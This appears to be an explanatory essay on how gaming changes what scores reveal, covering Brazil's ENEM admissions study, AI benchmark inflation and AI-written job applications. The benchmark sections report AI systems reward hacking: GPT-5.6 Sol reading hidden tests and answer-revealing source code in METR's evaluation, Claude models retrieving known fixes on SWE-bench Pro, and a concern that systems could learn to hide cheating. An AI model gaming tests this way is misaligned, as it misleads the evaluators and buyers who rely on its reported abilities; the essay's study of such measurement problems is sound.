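Each federal university used to set its own entrance exam and decided for itself when to replace it with the ENEM. Those in São Paulo switched immediately, while those in Minas Gerais and Rio de Janeiro mostly waited until 2013. About 81% of federal university students attend a university in the state where they were born, so how much the ENEM mattered to a student depended largely on where she lived and when she finished school.

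The ENEM already had some stakes before the local universities switched to it, because it counted for admission to universities in other states and for financial aid at private ones. Ambitious students were also preparing for their local university's own exam, so the switch probably changed which exam they prepared for more than how much they prepared.

### Comparing similar students

Many more people took the ENEM once it counted for admission, so comparing scores before and after would mean comparing different groups. Reyes and colleagues kept only final-year students at schools that appeared in the government's performance reports every year from 2005 to 2015. Many students at these schools took the exam whether or not they needed it for university. The 2.5 million students in the sample were better off than the average test taker, and their number and family background did not change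 significantly as the stakes rose.

The method, called *difference-in-differences*, works like Ferri and colleagues' comparison of companies that came under the pay disclosure rules at different times. If the score gap between private-school and public-school students grows by 0.15 standard deviations in a state whose universities switch, and by 0.05 over the same years in a state whose universities have not yet switched, the estimated effect of the switch is the difference, 0.10 standard deviations.

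Reyes and colleagues applied this idea to all 27 states, measuring stakes by the share of a state's new federal university students who were admitted through the ENEM. Their main estimates are for a rise in that share from 0 to 100%. In a typical state it rose by 50 to 60 percentage points, so the actual effects there were roughly half to two thirds as large.

They then linked the exam records to a census of college students from 2010 to 2019 and to wage records for formal employees from 2016 to 2018. This part of the study covers 1.27 million students.

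### Private-school students pulled further ahead

| Part of the exam | Private–public gap at low stakes (standard deviations) | Growth in the gap | Growth as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 1.36 | 0.16 | 12% |
| Language | 0.84 | 0.08 | 9% |
| Natural science | 1.06 | 0.07 | 6% |
| Social science | 1.01 | 0.08 | 8% |
| Average of the four | 1.23 | 0.11 | 9% |
| Essay | 0.78 | 0.10 | 13% |

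On the four-subject average, private-school students gained about 0.10 standard deviations, and public-school students' scores did not change significantly. With other samples and methods, the gap between the two groups' averages grew by 0.05 to 0.14 standard deviations. Gaps also widened between white and non-white students and between richer and poorer ones.

The effect on admissions was larger than these figures suggest. A private-school student whose low-stakes score would have been just enough to get her into the median federal programme in her state could now get into one at the 58th percentile.

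The students who gained most already had higher scores. In the muddling model, this means gaming ability and natural scores were positively correlated, which is the case where gaming reduces a score's information least.

### Scores predicted college results better

Reyes and colleagues measured informativeness by the correlation between ENEM scores and later results. The table adds R², the square of that correlation.

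| Later result | Correlation at low stakes | Increase at high stakes | R² at low and high stakes | Increase among students on the same programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in college | 0.372 | 0.036 | 13.8% → 16.6% | – |
| Earned a degree by 2019 | 0.257 | 0.033 | 6.6% → 8.4% | 0.038 |
| Still at college after three years | 0.142 | 0.033 | 2.0% → 3.1% | 0.043 |
| Finished within five years of enrolling | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.5% → 1.3% | 0.035 |

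Reyes and colleagues summarise the increases in the correlations with persistence and graduation as roughly 10 to 30%. The correlation with finishing within five years rose by 62%, but from a very low starting point. Even after the increases, scores accounted for little of the variation in who stayed or finished, partly because correlations with yes-or-no results tend to be low. The correlation between scores and the share of course credits that students completed barely changed, rising by only 0.003 from 0.214 at low stakes.

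The last column compares students taking the same subject at the same college, so better courses cannot explain much of the link between scores and results. The increases there are about as large and statistically more reliable. Because there are only 27 states, Reyes and colleagues ran a second, stricter test of whether chance could explain the results. In that test, increases as large as those in the third column for earning a degree and for finishing on time would occur by chance about 14% of the time. For the increases in the last column, the figure is 3% or less.

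The same-programme comparison has the same weakness as the studies of American colleges, because it includes only students who were admitted. Before the switch, students with poor ENEM scores could get onto a demanding course through the university's own exam, and their other strengths lowered the correlation between ENEM scores and results. Few such students got in after the switch, so the correlation could rise even if the scores were no more informative than before. But students admitted by ENEM score have similar ENEM scores, which lowers the correlation. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but only about a fifth of the sample's college students were at federal universities.

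The earnings results are inconclusive. The correlation between scores and hourly wages rose from 0.20 to about 0.25, but the correlation with the logarithm of wages, which gives less weight to very high earners, fell from 0.36 to 0.33. Neither change passed the stricter test. Wage data covered only about a quarter of the students, many of whom were still at college. Reyes and colleagues claimed some evidence in their October 2023 draft that high-stakes scores predicted earnings better, but dropped the claim in 2024.

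### What the private-school students got better at

Preparation seems to explain much of the growth in the gap. Reyes and colleagues identified private schools that used a curriculum from one of four test-preparation companies. The gap between these schools and public schools grew by 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 for all private schools. The gap between students who had taken a preparation course and those who had not grew by 0.23. The share of students taking such courses did not change, so this gap may have grown because the courses switched their content to the ENEM.

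The gains went beyond a few tricks. Private-school students' lead in the share of maths questions answered correctly grew by 2.4 percentage points, with increases in all seven topic areas. Reyes and colleagues also compared the maths questions with a popular study guide that promised one topic a day to pass the ENEM. The lead grew by 2.5 points on questions that needed concepts from the guide and by 2.3 on the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain.

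They also report, on weaker evidence, that private-school students gained most on the skills that best predict college results. Students who answered a typical question correctly were about 4.7 percentage points more likely to be in college three years later than those who got it wrong. This gap was about 0.2 points larger for skills where the private-school lead had grown by one standard deviation more than average. Controlling for question difficulty reduced the increase to 0.06 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The link held up better for wages and for finishing a course on time, but it did not appear in natural science or social science.

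### Where the extra information came from

In an appendix, Reyes and colleagues set out a model of how higher stakes can make a score more informative. A student's low-stakes score is a plus luck, and her high-stakes score is a + e plus luck, where a corresponds to her natural score and e to the points she gains from extra preparation and effort. Her college success is

Y = αa + βe + γX + v + luck

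where X is her family background and v stands for strengths that the exam does not measure. The score and college success have a higher covariance at high stakes if

γ·Cov(X, e) + (α + β)·Cov(a, e) + Cov(v, e) + β·Var(e) > 0

The first term is positive if richer students prepare more and family background also helps them at college. The second and third are positive if students who would do well at college anyway prepare more. The last is positive if preparation teaches something useful.

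This condition is easier to meet than the one for R² to rise, because preparation also spreads scores out, and the correlation divides the covariance by that spread. Suppose a and e each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, α is 1, β is 0.2, and nothing else matters. The covariance rises from 1 to 1.2, but the standard deviation of scores rises from 1 to 1.41, so the correlation falls by 15%. The correlations in Brazil rose, so the scores met the harder condition.

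Family background accounts for part of the rise. After the researchers adjusted for private schooling, family income, parents' education and race, the increase in the correlation with staying at college for three years fell from 0.033 to 0.021. When they also compared students only with others from the same high school, it fell to 0.006. For finishing within five years, the increase fell from 0.044 to 0.018 and then to 0.008. (The increase for enrolling in college mostly survived both steps.)

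Much of the extra information that higher stakes gave about who would stay at college therefore came from differences between students' schools. A university that already knew each student's school would have learned much less from the higher stakes. Brazilian federal universities did not take the school itself into account, although many reserved places for public-school, poorer or Black students. The high-stakes score still helped a little within such groups, since the 0.021 is statistically significant.

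### Three ways to explain the rise

The result contradicts the idea that gaming always makes a score less useful, but it is consistent with Frankel and Kartik's theorem. The theorem is about how well a score reveals the natural score, while Reyes and colleagues measured how well it predicts college results. Moderate gaming can improve that prediction, as it did for the college that wanted ¾η + ¼γ.

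The first explanation, which Reyes and colleagues favour, is that preparation reveals or builds qualities that colleges value. The broad gains across skills and the rise among students on the same programme both fit this. But part of the increase disappears when students from the same high school are compared, and that part seems to reflect family and school advantages more than individual diligence.

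Students may also have tried harder on test day, which would have removed differences in effort that made the low-stakes scores noisy. Private-school students had more reason to try, because most public-school students scored too far below the admission cutoffs for a few extra points to matter. The data contain no measure of effort. Larger gains at test-preparation schools suggest that preparation raised scores, but those schools may also attract students who care more about the result.

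Some indirect evidence weighs against a large role for exam-day behaviour. Borges and Estevan (2025), in *Gender and task rewards in exams*, find that higher rewards in Brazilian admission exams widen the gap between men and women. Other researchers have attributed such gaps to men and women responding differently to competitive pressure. But the ENEM gender gap did not change significantly, and Reyes and colleagues think this is because the effects they found come mostly from months of preparation. Answers to individual questions could provide a better test. If exam-day effort had improved, the gains should be largest near the end of each day's paper, where tired students are most likely to guess.

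The third explanation is that the stakes were still low enough for an increase to help, but a further increase would do harm. The study cannot test this. It assumes every extra point in the share of places filled through the ENEM has the same effect, so it would miss a curve that rises and then falls. That share also measures how many places depend on the exam, not how much each place is worth.

### Bought coaching and cheating

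The result applies best to preparation like Brazil's, where private schools teach towards the exam for much of the school day and the exam follows the high-school curriculum. A short commercial course may raise scores by a similar amount without teaching as much, so the size of a gain is weak evidence of whether it reflects useful learning. Private-school students in Brazil gained 0.14 standard deviations in maths and 0.07 in language, close to the 0.11 and 0.06 that Domingue and Briggs estimated for an American coaching course.

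Paid coaching can make scores better predictors while making admissions less fair. If rich parents pay for lessons that raise scores but teach nothing, and their money later keeps their children in college, the first term of the model is positive and scores predict graduation better. A college that wanted only to predict graduation would gain, but poorer applicants would lose places.

Cheating is even further from what the study observed. A student who buys the answers learns nothing, so β is zero for her gain. If cheats are also less conscientious than other students, the terms that link gains to other strengths are negative, and the score becomes less informative.

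### Why school accountability tests give a different picture

Many researchers regard low-stakes tests as the better measure of learning, largely because of studies of tests used to judge schools. Reyes and colleagues review these studies. Teachers under pressure have focused on a narrow set of skills, influenced which pupils took the test and, in some cases, cheated. Gains on high-stakes tests do not always appear on low-stakes tests of the same pupils.

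These findings are compatible with those from Brazil because the two kinds of study address different questions. Suppose a school drills its pupils in question formats, and each gains 10 points without learning anything. An official who compares this year's average with last year's will wrongly conclude that the school has improved. But a college choosing among those pupils loses no information, because the differences between their scores haven't changed.

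Who does the gaming also matters. A student's own preparation may reflect diligence, but when a school raises its students' scores to protect its reputation, the gain depends mostly on its teachers.

Throughout the period, newspapers ranked schools by their average ENEM scores. No public money depended on the rankings, but they gave schools a reason to raise scores, so even the low-stakes scores may include some gaming by schools. Schwartzman and Knobel (2016), in *High-stakes Entrance Examinations*, object to the exam on other grounds, including that its dominance in admissions effectively shapes what high schools teach. Better predictions of graduation would not resolve that objection.

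Reyes and colleagues say theirs is the first study in this literature to compare how well high-stakes and low-stakes scores predict students' later results. The accountability studies mostly compared one test with another, so they don't show whether drilling made scores worse predictors of how pupils did at college.

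## Benchmark scores that AI systems and their developers can inflate

AI developers publish their systems' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. Buyers use the scores to choose a system, and researchers use them to judge how fast the field is progressing. Here the observer is judging the AI itself, unlike an employer who reads an AI-written application to judge the applicant.

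A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a system passes. The system's natural score is the share it would pass on new tasks of the same kind that neither it nor its developer could have prepared for.

A developer can inflate a system's score by tuning the system to the test, training it on leaked questions, or entering many versions and publishing the best result. The system itself can also inflate the score by exploiting the marking scheme, for example by finding an answer instead of working it out. As with the job applicants, the ranking suffers only if some systems gain more than others.

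### Leaked questions and lenient marking

Developers train language models on much of the same public internet, which contains many benchmark questions and answers, so different developers' models may have seen roughly the same questions. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, checked whether this exposure changes rankings. They used data that other researchers released in 2024 on 47 public models, which had answered four older benchmarks in the original wording and in paraphrase. A model that had memorised the published questions should do better on the originals than on the paraphrases.

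The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed a clear advantage that other models did not share. The largest advantage was about 16 points, for one model on a test of grade-school maths.

The method can detect uneven leaks. Xiao and Cheng also had data on small models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. One of these fell 17 places on the maths test when the ranking switched to paraphrases, while a model trained only on legitimate practice material did not fall. But the method reveals little about inflation that all models share, because a paraphrase can be harder than the original. On one benchmark, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. The method also misses models that trained on paraphrases. And because the 47 models differ widely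 in ability, the ratio k is small and a few points of uneven inflation hardly matter, though they matter much more to a buyer choosing among the best three.

The same exposure to leaked questions can inflate models' scores by different amounts. In eight cases where small models trained on leaked questions in the same way, the average gain was about 19 points, with a standard deviation of 15.

Lenient marking can also inflate scores. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bugs from open-source software. A system receives the code and a description of the bug, and it succeeds if its fix passes tests it cannot see. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way of writing stricter tests that catch plausible but wrong fixes. These tests lowered the scores of 14 models, all using the same simple tools, by 12.8 to 19.0 points. The best model stayed first, and none of the top eleven moved more than one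 place. The old scores account for about 95% of the variation in the new ones.

Rankings were less stable among agents, which combine a model with a developer's own software. According to conference slides on *SWE-ABS*, all of the top 30 agents changed rank under the stricter tests, and the leader fell to fifth. Agents near the top have similar scores, so small differences in how many points each one loses can reorder them. Not all of this inflation is gaming, since a system can submit a partly correct fix without exploiting anything. Stricter tests can't detect leaked solutions, because a system that has memorised the correct fix will pass them too.

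### Private tries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI systems by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous systems and picks the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores roughly as chess federations rate players. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that the site let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions, Google tested 10 and academic laboratories tested none.

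A developer who publishes only the best of many scores benefits from luck. To measure this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a second model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Part of that second gap may reflect a real difference between the versions, and choosing a version that users prefer is not gaming.

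Suppose luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, luck adds nothing to the score of a developer with one entry, but the best of ten identical entries will score about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20. This inflation would do no harm if every developer had the same number of tries, or if the site published how many tries each had so that readers could correct for it. But few people knew about the private versions.

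Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differ in quality as well as luck, and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. But they summarize the same results as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Access to Arena's data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Such training is close to pure gaming, and developers with more Arena data can do more of it.

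Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site and says the site showed its models to users less often than other models. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for a rival to repeat.

### When one system has seen more of the test

Leaks can also be very uneven. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, word for word and with the correct answers.

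Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of one programming test and 85% of a science test in this way. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of the programming test and none of the science test. Qin and colleagues then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking as wrong every question the model had reproduced.

| Base model | Original average | Average with reproduced questions marked wrong |
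|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first to last. That is strong evidence of uneven leakage, but it doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four, because the correction assumes that ERNIE could not have answered any reproduced question without having memorised it. On the grade-school maths test, ERNIE reproduced 80% of the questions, and marking those wrong cut its score from 91% to 17%. The 17 points all come from the other 20% of questions, so it got about 86% of those right. Either it could have answered most of the test without memorising it, or it had also memorised questions that it did not reproduce. ERNIE could belong at the top or the bottom of the table, depending on which is true.

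Altered questions avoid some of this guesswork. Hugh Zhang and others wrote a fresh version of a grade-school maths test in 2024, and researchers now do the same for programming. Qin and colleagues reran MaxxBench, a 2026 study that made small changes to 89 coding tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Most of the drop was common to both models, and Kimi's lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. The original tasks came from DeepSWE, a benchmark that people wrote from scratch to limit leaks, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Some of the drop may only mean that the altered tasks are harder, and two models are too few to tell.

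### Systems that look up the answer

A system can also find answers during the test. Benchmarks built from open-source projects use bugs that have already been fixed, so a system with access to the internet or a project's history may find the fix there. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study of this by Cursor, which sells a coding assistant. An automated auditor judged that a leading system, Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting, had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro.

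Cursor then closed off both routes and ran the test again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point. The drops on a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, were smaller but still changed the ranking. Among Jain's 18 combinations of model and setting, Opus 4.6 rose from 15th to 8th and Composer 2.5 fell from 9th to last. The standard scores account for about 77% of the variation in the stricter ones, compared with 95% for the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS*.

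Some of the lost points may have been earned through legitimate use of the internet, such as reading documentation. Cursor also has its own benchmark to promote, but it probably wouldn't have published these results for Composer if it were trying to make itself look good.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had put together. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults that pushed scores in opposite directions.

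The first kind of fault lowers the scores of systems that solve the tasks honestly. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

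That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A system that had never seen the answers would therefore be very unlikely to score above 84%, even if it fixed every bug correctly. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

The second fault is leakage, which raises scores. OpenAI used one of its models to elicit answers from three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task description left out.

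A model that remembers the answers to those 31 tasks can gain up to about 6 points, as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training.

The audit is weaker evidence about rankings, because it shows that all three models had seen some answers but not how much each had gained from them. The 138 problems are also ones that a strong model had struggled with, so we can infer little from them about the other 362.

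### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the system completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the system had cheated so often.

METR considers a system to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. Sol, for example, gained access to hidden tests and to source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same set-up. Three simple ways to treat such attempts give very different results.

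| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What it assumes about those attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol would never have succeeded honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Sol would have succeeded as often as on similar tasks where it did not cheat |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Sol would always have succeeded honestly |

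A small example shows why none of the three recovers the natural score. Suppose a system attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Let q be the share of those four that it would have solved if it had not cheated. Its natural score is

0.3 + 0.4q

Counting cheating as failure assumes that q is 0 and gives a score of 30%, while counting it as success assumes that q is 1 and gives 70%. Leaving out the four tasks where the system cheated gives three successes in six, or 50%, which is right only if q is 0.5.

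The value of q depends on why the system cheated. It is close to 0 if the system was stuck, but could be close to 1 if the shortcut was simply quicker. A run that ended in cheating seldom shows which reason applied. Suppose a second system has the same ten results as the first, but its q is 0.1 instead of 0.9. Its natural score is 34%, compared with 66% for the first, but all three rules rank the two systems equally.

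With Sol, the problem was worst on the longest tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of these tasks, so the middle confidence interval is very wide. Counting the cheating attempts as successes produced a figure far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, so the 270-hour figure is an extrapolation.

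The choice of rule also changes Sol's rank. At 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. Above 270 hours, it would be well ahead of both. A fixed correction would be fair if all systems cheated equally often and had the same q, but Sol's cheating rate was unusually high.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems. In the muddling model's terms, it gave the score almost no weight and went back to what it already believed. (OpenAI had to approve the report and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

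Testers could repair the flaws Sol exploited and run the tasks again, as Cursor did when it blocked internet access. That would measure q directly, unless the system found another flaw. The new result would also depend on the instructions, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often systems cheat.

### What skill at cheating reveals

To find and exploit a flaw in a marking scheme, a system has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the tests operate and carry out a plan. Honest programming uses the same skills. If more capable systems find more flaws, gamed scores may still rank systems in roughly the right order.

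Cursor's results weakly suggest that stronger systems tend to gain more from looking up answers. Among the 18 entries on the second benchmark, the correlation between the stricter score and the number of points lost is about +0.4. But Composer 2.5 had the lowest stricter score on the list and one of the largest losses, and Jain reports generally smaller gaps for OpenAI's GPT models than for the newest Claude models. Gaming ability here combines the skill to find a shortcut with a readiness to use it, and that readiness seems to depend partly on how the developer trained the system.

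A good score can also mislead about usefulness when nobody has cheated. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the automated marking of SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts. It concludes that maintainers would reject many of the fixes that pass. METR does not see this as a basic limit on the systems' abilities, and suggests that better prompting or human feedback could help.

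The readiness to cheat matters more to someone who plans to let a system work unsupervised. The college in the earlier examples valued gaming ability, but this buyer would count it against the system. Suppose quality is η − ½γ, where the natural score η and gaming ability γ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Without gaming, R² is 0.80. If each unit of gaming ability adds one point to the score, R² falls to 0.10, compared with 0.50 for a buyer who cares only about the natural score. A company that wants a system to search the company's own software for weaknesses could value gaming ability.

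Unlike the score, records of what a system did during the test can separate the two traits. In its report on Sol, METR even took some comfort in the system's cheating, because it was open enough for testers to see. If testers saw much less cheating in future systems, METR would worry that the systems had learned to hide it. If they had, testers would be like the investors in Fischer and Verrecchia's model, who know that some managers inflate their earnings but not which ones.

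### Gaming without a stake in the result

In the models of earnings and exams, people game a score because they want the observer to think well of them. AI developers fit these models, since a high rank can bring customers and investment, but it is less clear that AI systems do. A developer may reward a system in training whenever its work passes a set of tests, and the system may then learn to pass them by any means that works, without trying to influence what anyone concludes from the result.

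A developer can also inflate a score unintentionally. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how one of Poolside's models jumped by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend of training, to about 64%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. It had not improved on other benchmarks, and Poolside soon found and fixed the flaw the model was exploiting. Developers have a reason to look for such flaws because they need accurate scores for their own decisions, but they have less reason to look hard when they are about to advertise a score.

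This difference affects what happens when observers become sceptical. In the job test, applicants prepared less when the firm gave the score less weight, which limited the damage. A system that has learned to exploit tests will not stop because buyers discount its results, though other things do affect its cheating. Jain reports, for instance, that systems tried to cheat more often when their instructions told them to keep working without stopping.

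The models also assume that observers have had time to learn how much inflation to expect, but benchmarks rarely last long enough for that. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which Cursor later found the large drops. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the pass rate of leading systems on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI has since audited this benchmark too.

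Newer benchmarks may give clearer results for a while. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that scores spanned 70 points on DeepSWE and 30 on SWE-bench Pro, so uneven gaming should disturb the DeepSWE ranking less. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat suggests that leaked answers may have helped such models on SWE-bench Pro. But DeepSWE's tasks are also harder, so Haiku might have scored zero on them even if gaming had not inflated its 39%.

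## Job applications and essays written with AI

Applicants and students can now have an AI system write a cover letter, an admissions essay or a take-home exam in seconds. Almost anyone can use these tools, so gaming has become easier for everybody. This can muddle a score more or less than before, depending on how it changes the differences in people's ability to game.

### Cheaper gaming in the job test

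At stakes of 1, the firm's job test had an R² of 0.80.

Suppose an AI tool doubles everyone's gaming ability. The mean rises from 15 to 30, but the standard deviation also doubles, from 5 to 10, so k rises from 0.625 to 1.25. The equation for β then gives an R² of 0.62. Before the tool, an applicant with a gaming ability of 20 gained 8 more points from gaming than an applicant with an ability of 10. Their abilities are now 40 and 20, and the difference is about 12 points.

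Suppose the tool writes most of the application itself, so that people who were bad at gaming catch up. Everyone's gaming ability ends up close to 30, with a standard deviation of only 2. Then k falls to 0.25 and R² rises to 0.95. Applicants add 28 points on average instead of 12, yet the firm learns more than it did before the tool existed.

The second case depends on nearly everyone using the tool. The next table assumes that users' gaming ability has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2, while non-users stay at 15 and 5. The firm can't see who uses it. (A mixed group does not follow a bell curve, so these figures are for the best straight-line estimate.)

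| Share of applicants using AI | Average points added | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 13 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 15 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 23 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 28 | 0.95 |

The score is least informative when a little under half of the applicants use AI, and it recovers only when more than nine in ten do. Some applicants may not use AI because they can't pay for a good tool, and others because the rules forbid it. The choice of tool may matter too. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference holds whatever the candidate's quality.

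Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright reach a similar conclusion in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* In their model, applicants' access to AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, depending on how it changes experts' signals compared with non-experts' signals. They also ran experiments in hiring and start-up investing. Columbia Business School reports that AI made evaluators 4–9% worse at telling skilled candidates from less qualified ones.

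### Signals that consist only of effort

When all applicants game the job test equally, the firm can subtract the gaming and recover the score each would have got without it. A cover letter tailored to one job has no such natural score, because nobody would write one if no employer were going to read it. Like education in Spence's model, it is informative because the effort is easier for able applicants or more worthwhile for those who really want the job.

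Suppose three applicants have gaming abilities of 10, 20 and 30, and each unit adds one point to a letter's score. The letters score 10, 20 and 30, so an employer can identify the applicant with the most gaming ability. If AI gives all three a gaming ability of 40, every letter scores 40. Subtracting 40 from each score leaves three zeros, so the employer can't tell the applicants apart. In the job test, the same change would have raised the R² to 1.

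Lowering the cost of effort doesn't by itself destroy the signal. The three workers with productivities of 2, 4 and 6 chose 2, 8 and 18 units of education. If education cost everyone a tenth as much, they would choose 20, 80 and 180 units, and employers could still tell them apart. But a letter can only be tailored so far. If a perfect letter takes 18 units, then at a tenth of the old cost it would cost even the least productive worker only 0.9, and she would gain at least 2 by passing for a more productive worker. All three would write perfect letters, so employers couldn't tell them apart and would pay each the average of 4.

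### Cover letters on a freelancing site

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, workers spent an average of 1.5 minutes reading a job post and writing a proposal, but employers had little else to judge applicants by. Employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

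Galdin and Silbert had a language model mark each proposal on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood the task. They combined the marks into a score from 0 to 18 and gave no credit for customisation to workers who had pasted nearly the same text elsewhere. The later column below covers jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
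| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut worth as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point on the score, among hired workers | 1.7 percentage points | About 0 |

The last row comes closest to measuring informativeness. The later sample has only 1,659 hired workers, compared with 8,185 in the earlier one, but that is enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier sample's. As in the college studies, results are known only for the people selected, but this limit should hide more of the link between proposals and results in the earlier period, when employers relied more on proposals.

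The spread of scores grew, so proposals didn't all become alike. Workers used the site's own AI tool for 14% of applications after ChatGPT's release, and in 2024 those proposals scored 11.9 on average. Other workers may have used ChatGPT without Galdin and Silbert knowing. A high score could now come from a careful worker or from someone who had used AI, so the market looked more like the middle rows of the job-test table than like one where everyone games equally. Workers who spent longer on an application were still more likely to get five stars, by about as much as before. But employers can't see the time spent, and among proposals written with the site's tool, the ones that took longer scored lower.

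*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) looks more closely at that tool, which the site launched in April 2023 for workers on certain paid plans. Employers couldn't see who had it. The paper uses 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, and measures tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post. Tailoring improved by 0.16 standard deviations more for workers with access than for those without. Using the tool for a letter improved its tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters had been one standard deviation better than average gained only about half as much as the average worker, so the tool narrowed the differences among users.

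Employers soon gave less weight to tailored letters. After the launch, a well-tailored letter improved a worker's chance of a private conversation with the employer by 52% less than before, and its link with job offers disappeared. The link with conversations weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, so other people's use of AI also hurt workers who wrote their own letters. The drop was about 51% among employers who had recently hired on the site and 29% among the rest. GPT-4 had come out five weeks before the launch, so the site's tool may not be the only cause. Even before the launch, tailoring explained only 0.028% of the variation in who got a conversation, once other information was taken into account. These figures measure what employers responded to, which is not necessarily what predicted good work.

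Help with writing doesn't always make an application less useful to employers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a field experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which software that corrected job seekers' writing, without composing it for them, increased their hires and wages. The employers showed no sign of being less satisfied. If clumsy grammar is unrelated to how well someone will do the job, correcting it removes noise from the application.

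### Who gets hired

A signal can lose its value without much effect on who gets hired. To estimate that effect, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with no informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to charge more because their costs are higher, so they lose out when employers choose mainly on price. Wages fall by 5%, but employers end up about as well off as before because they pay less for less able workers.

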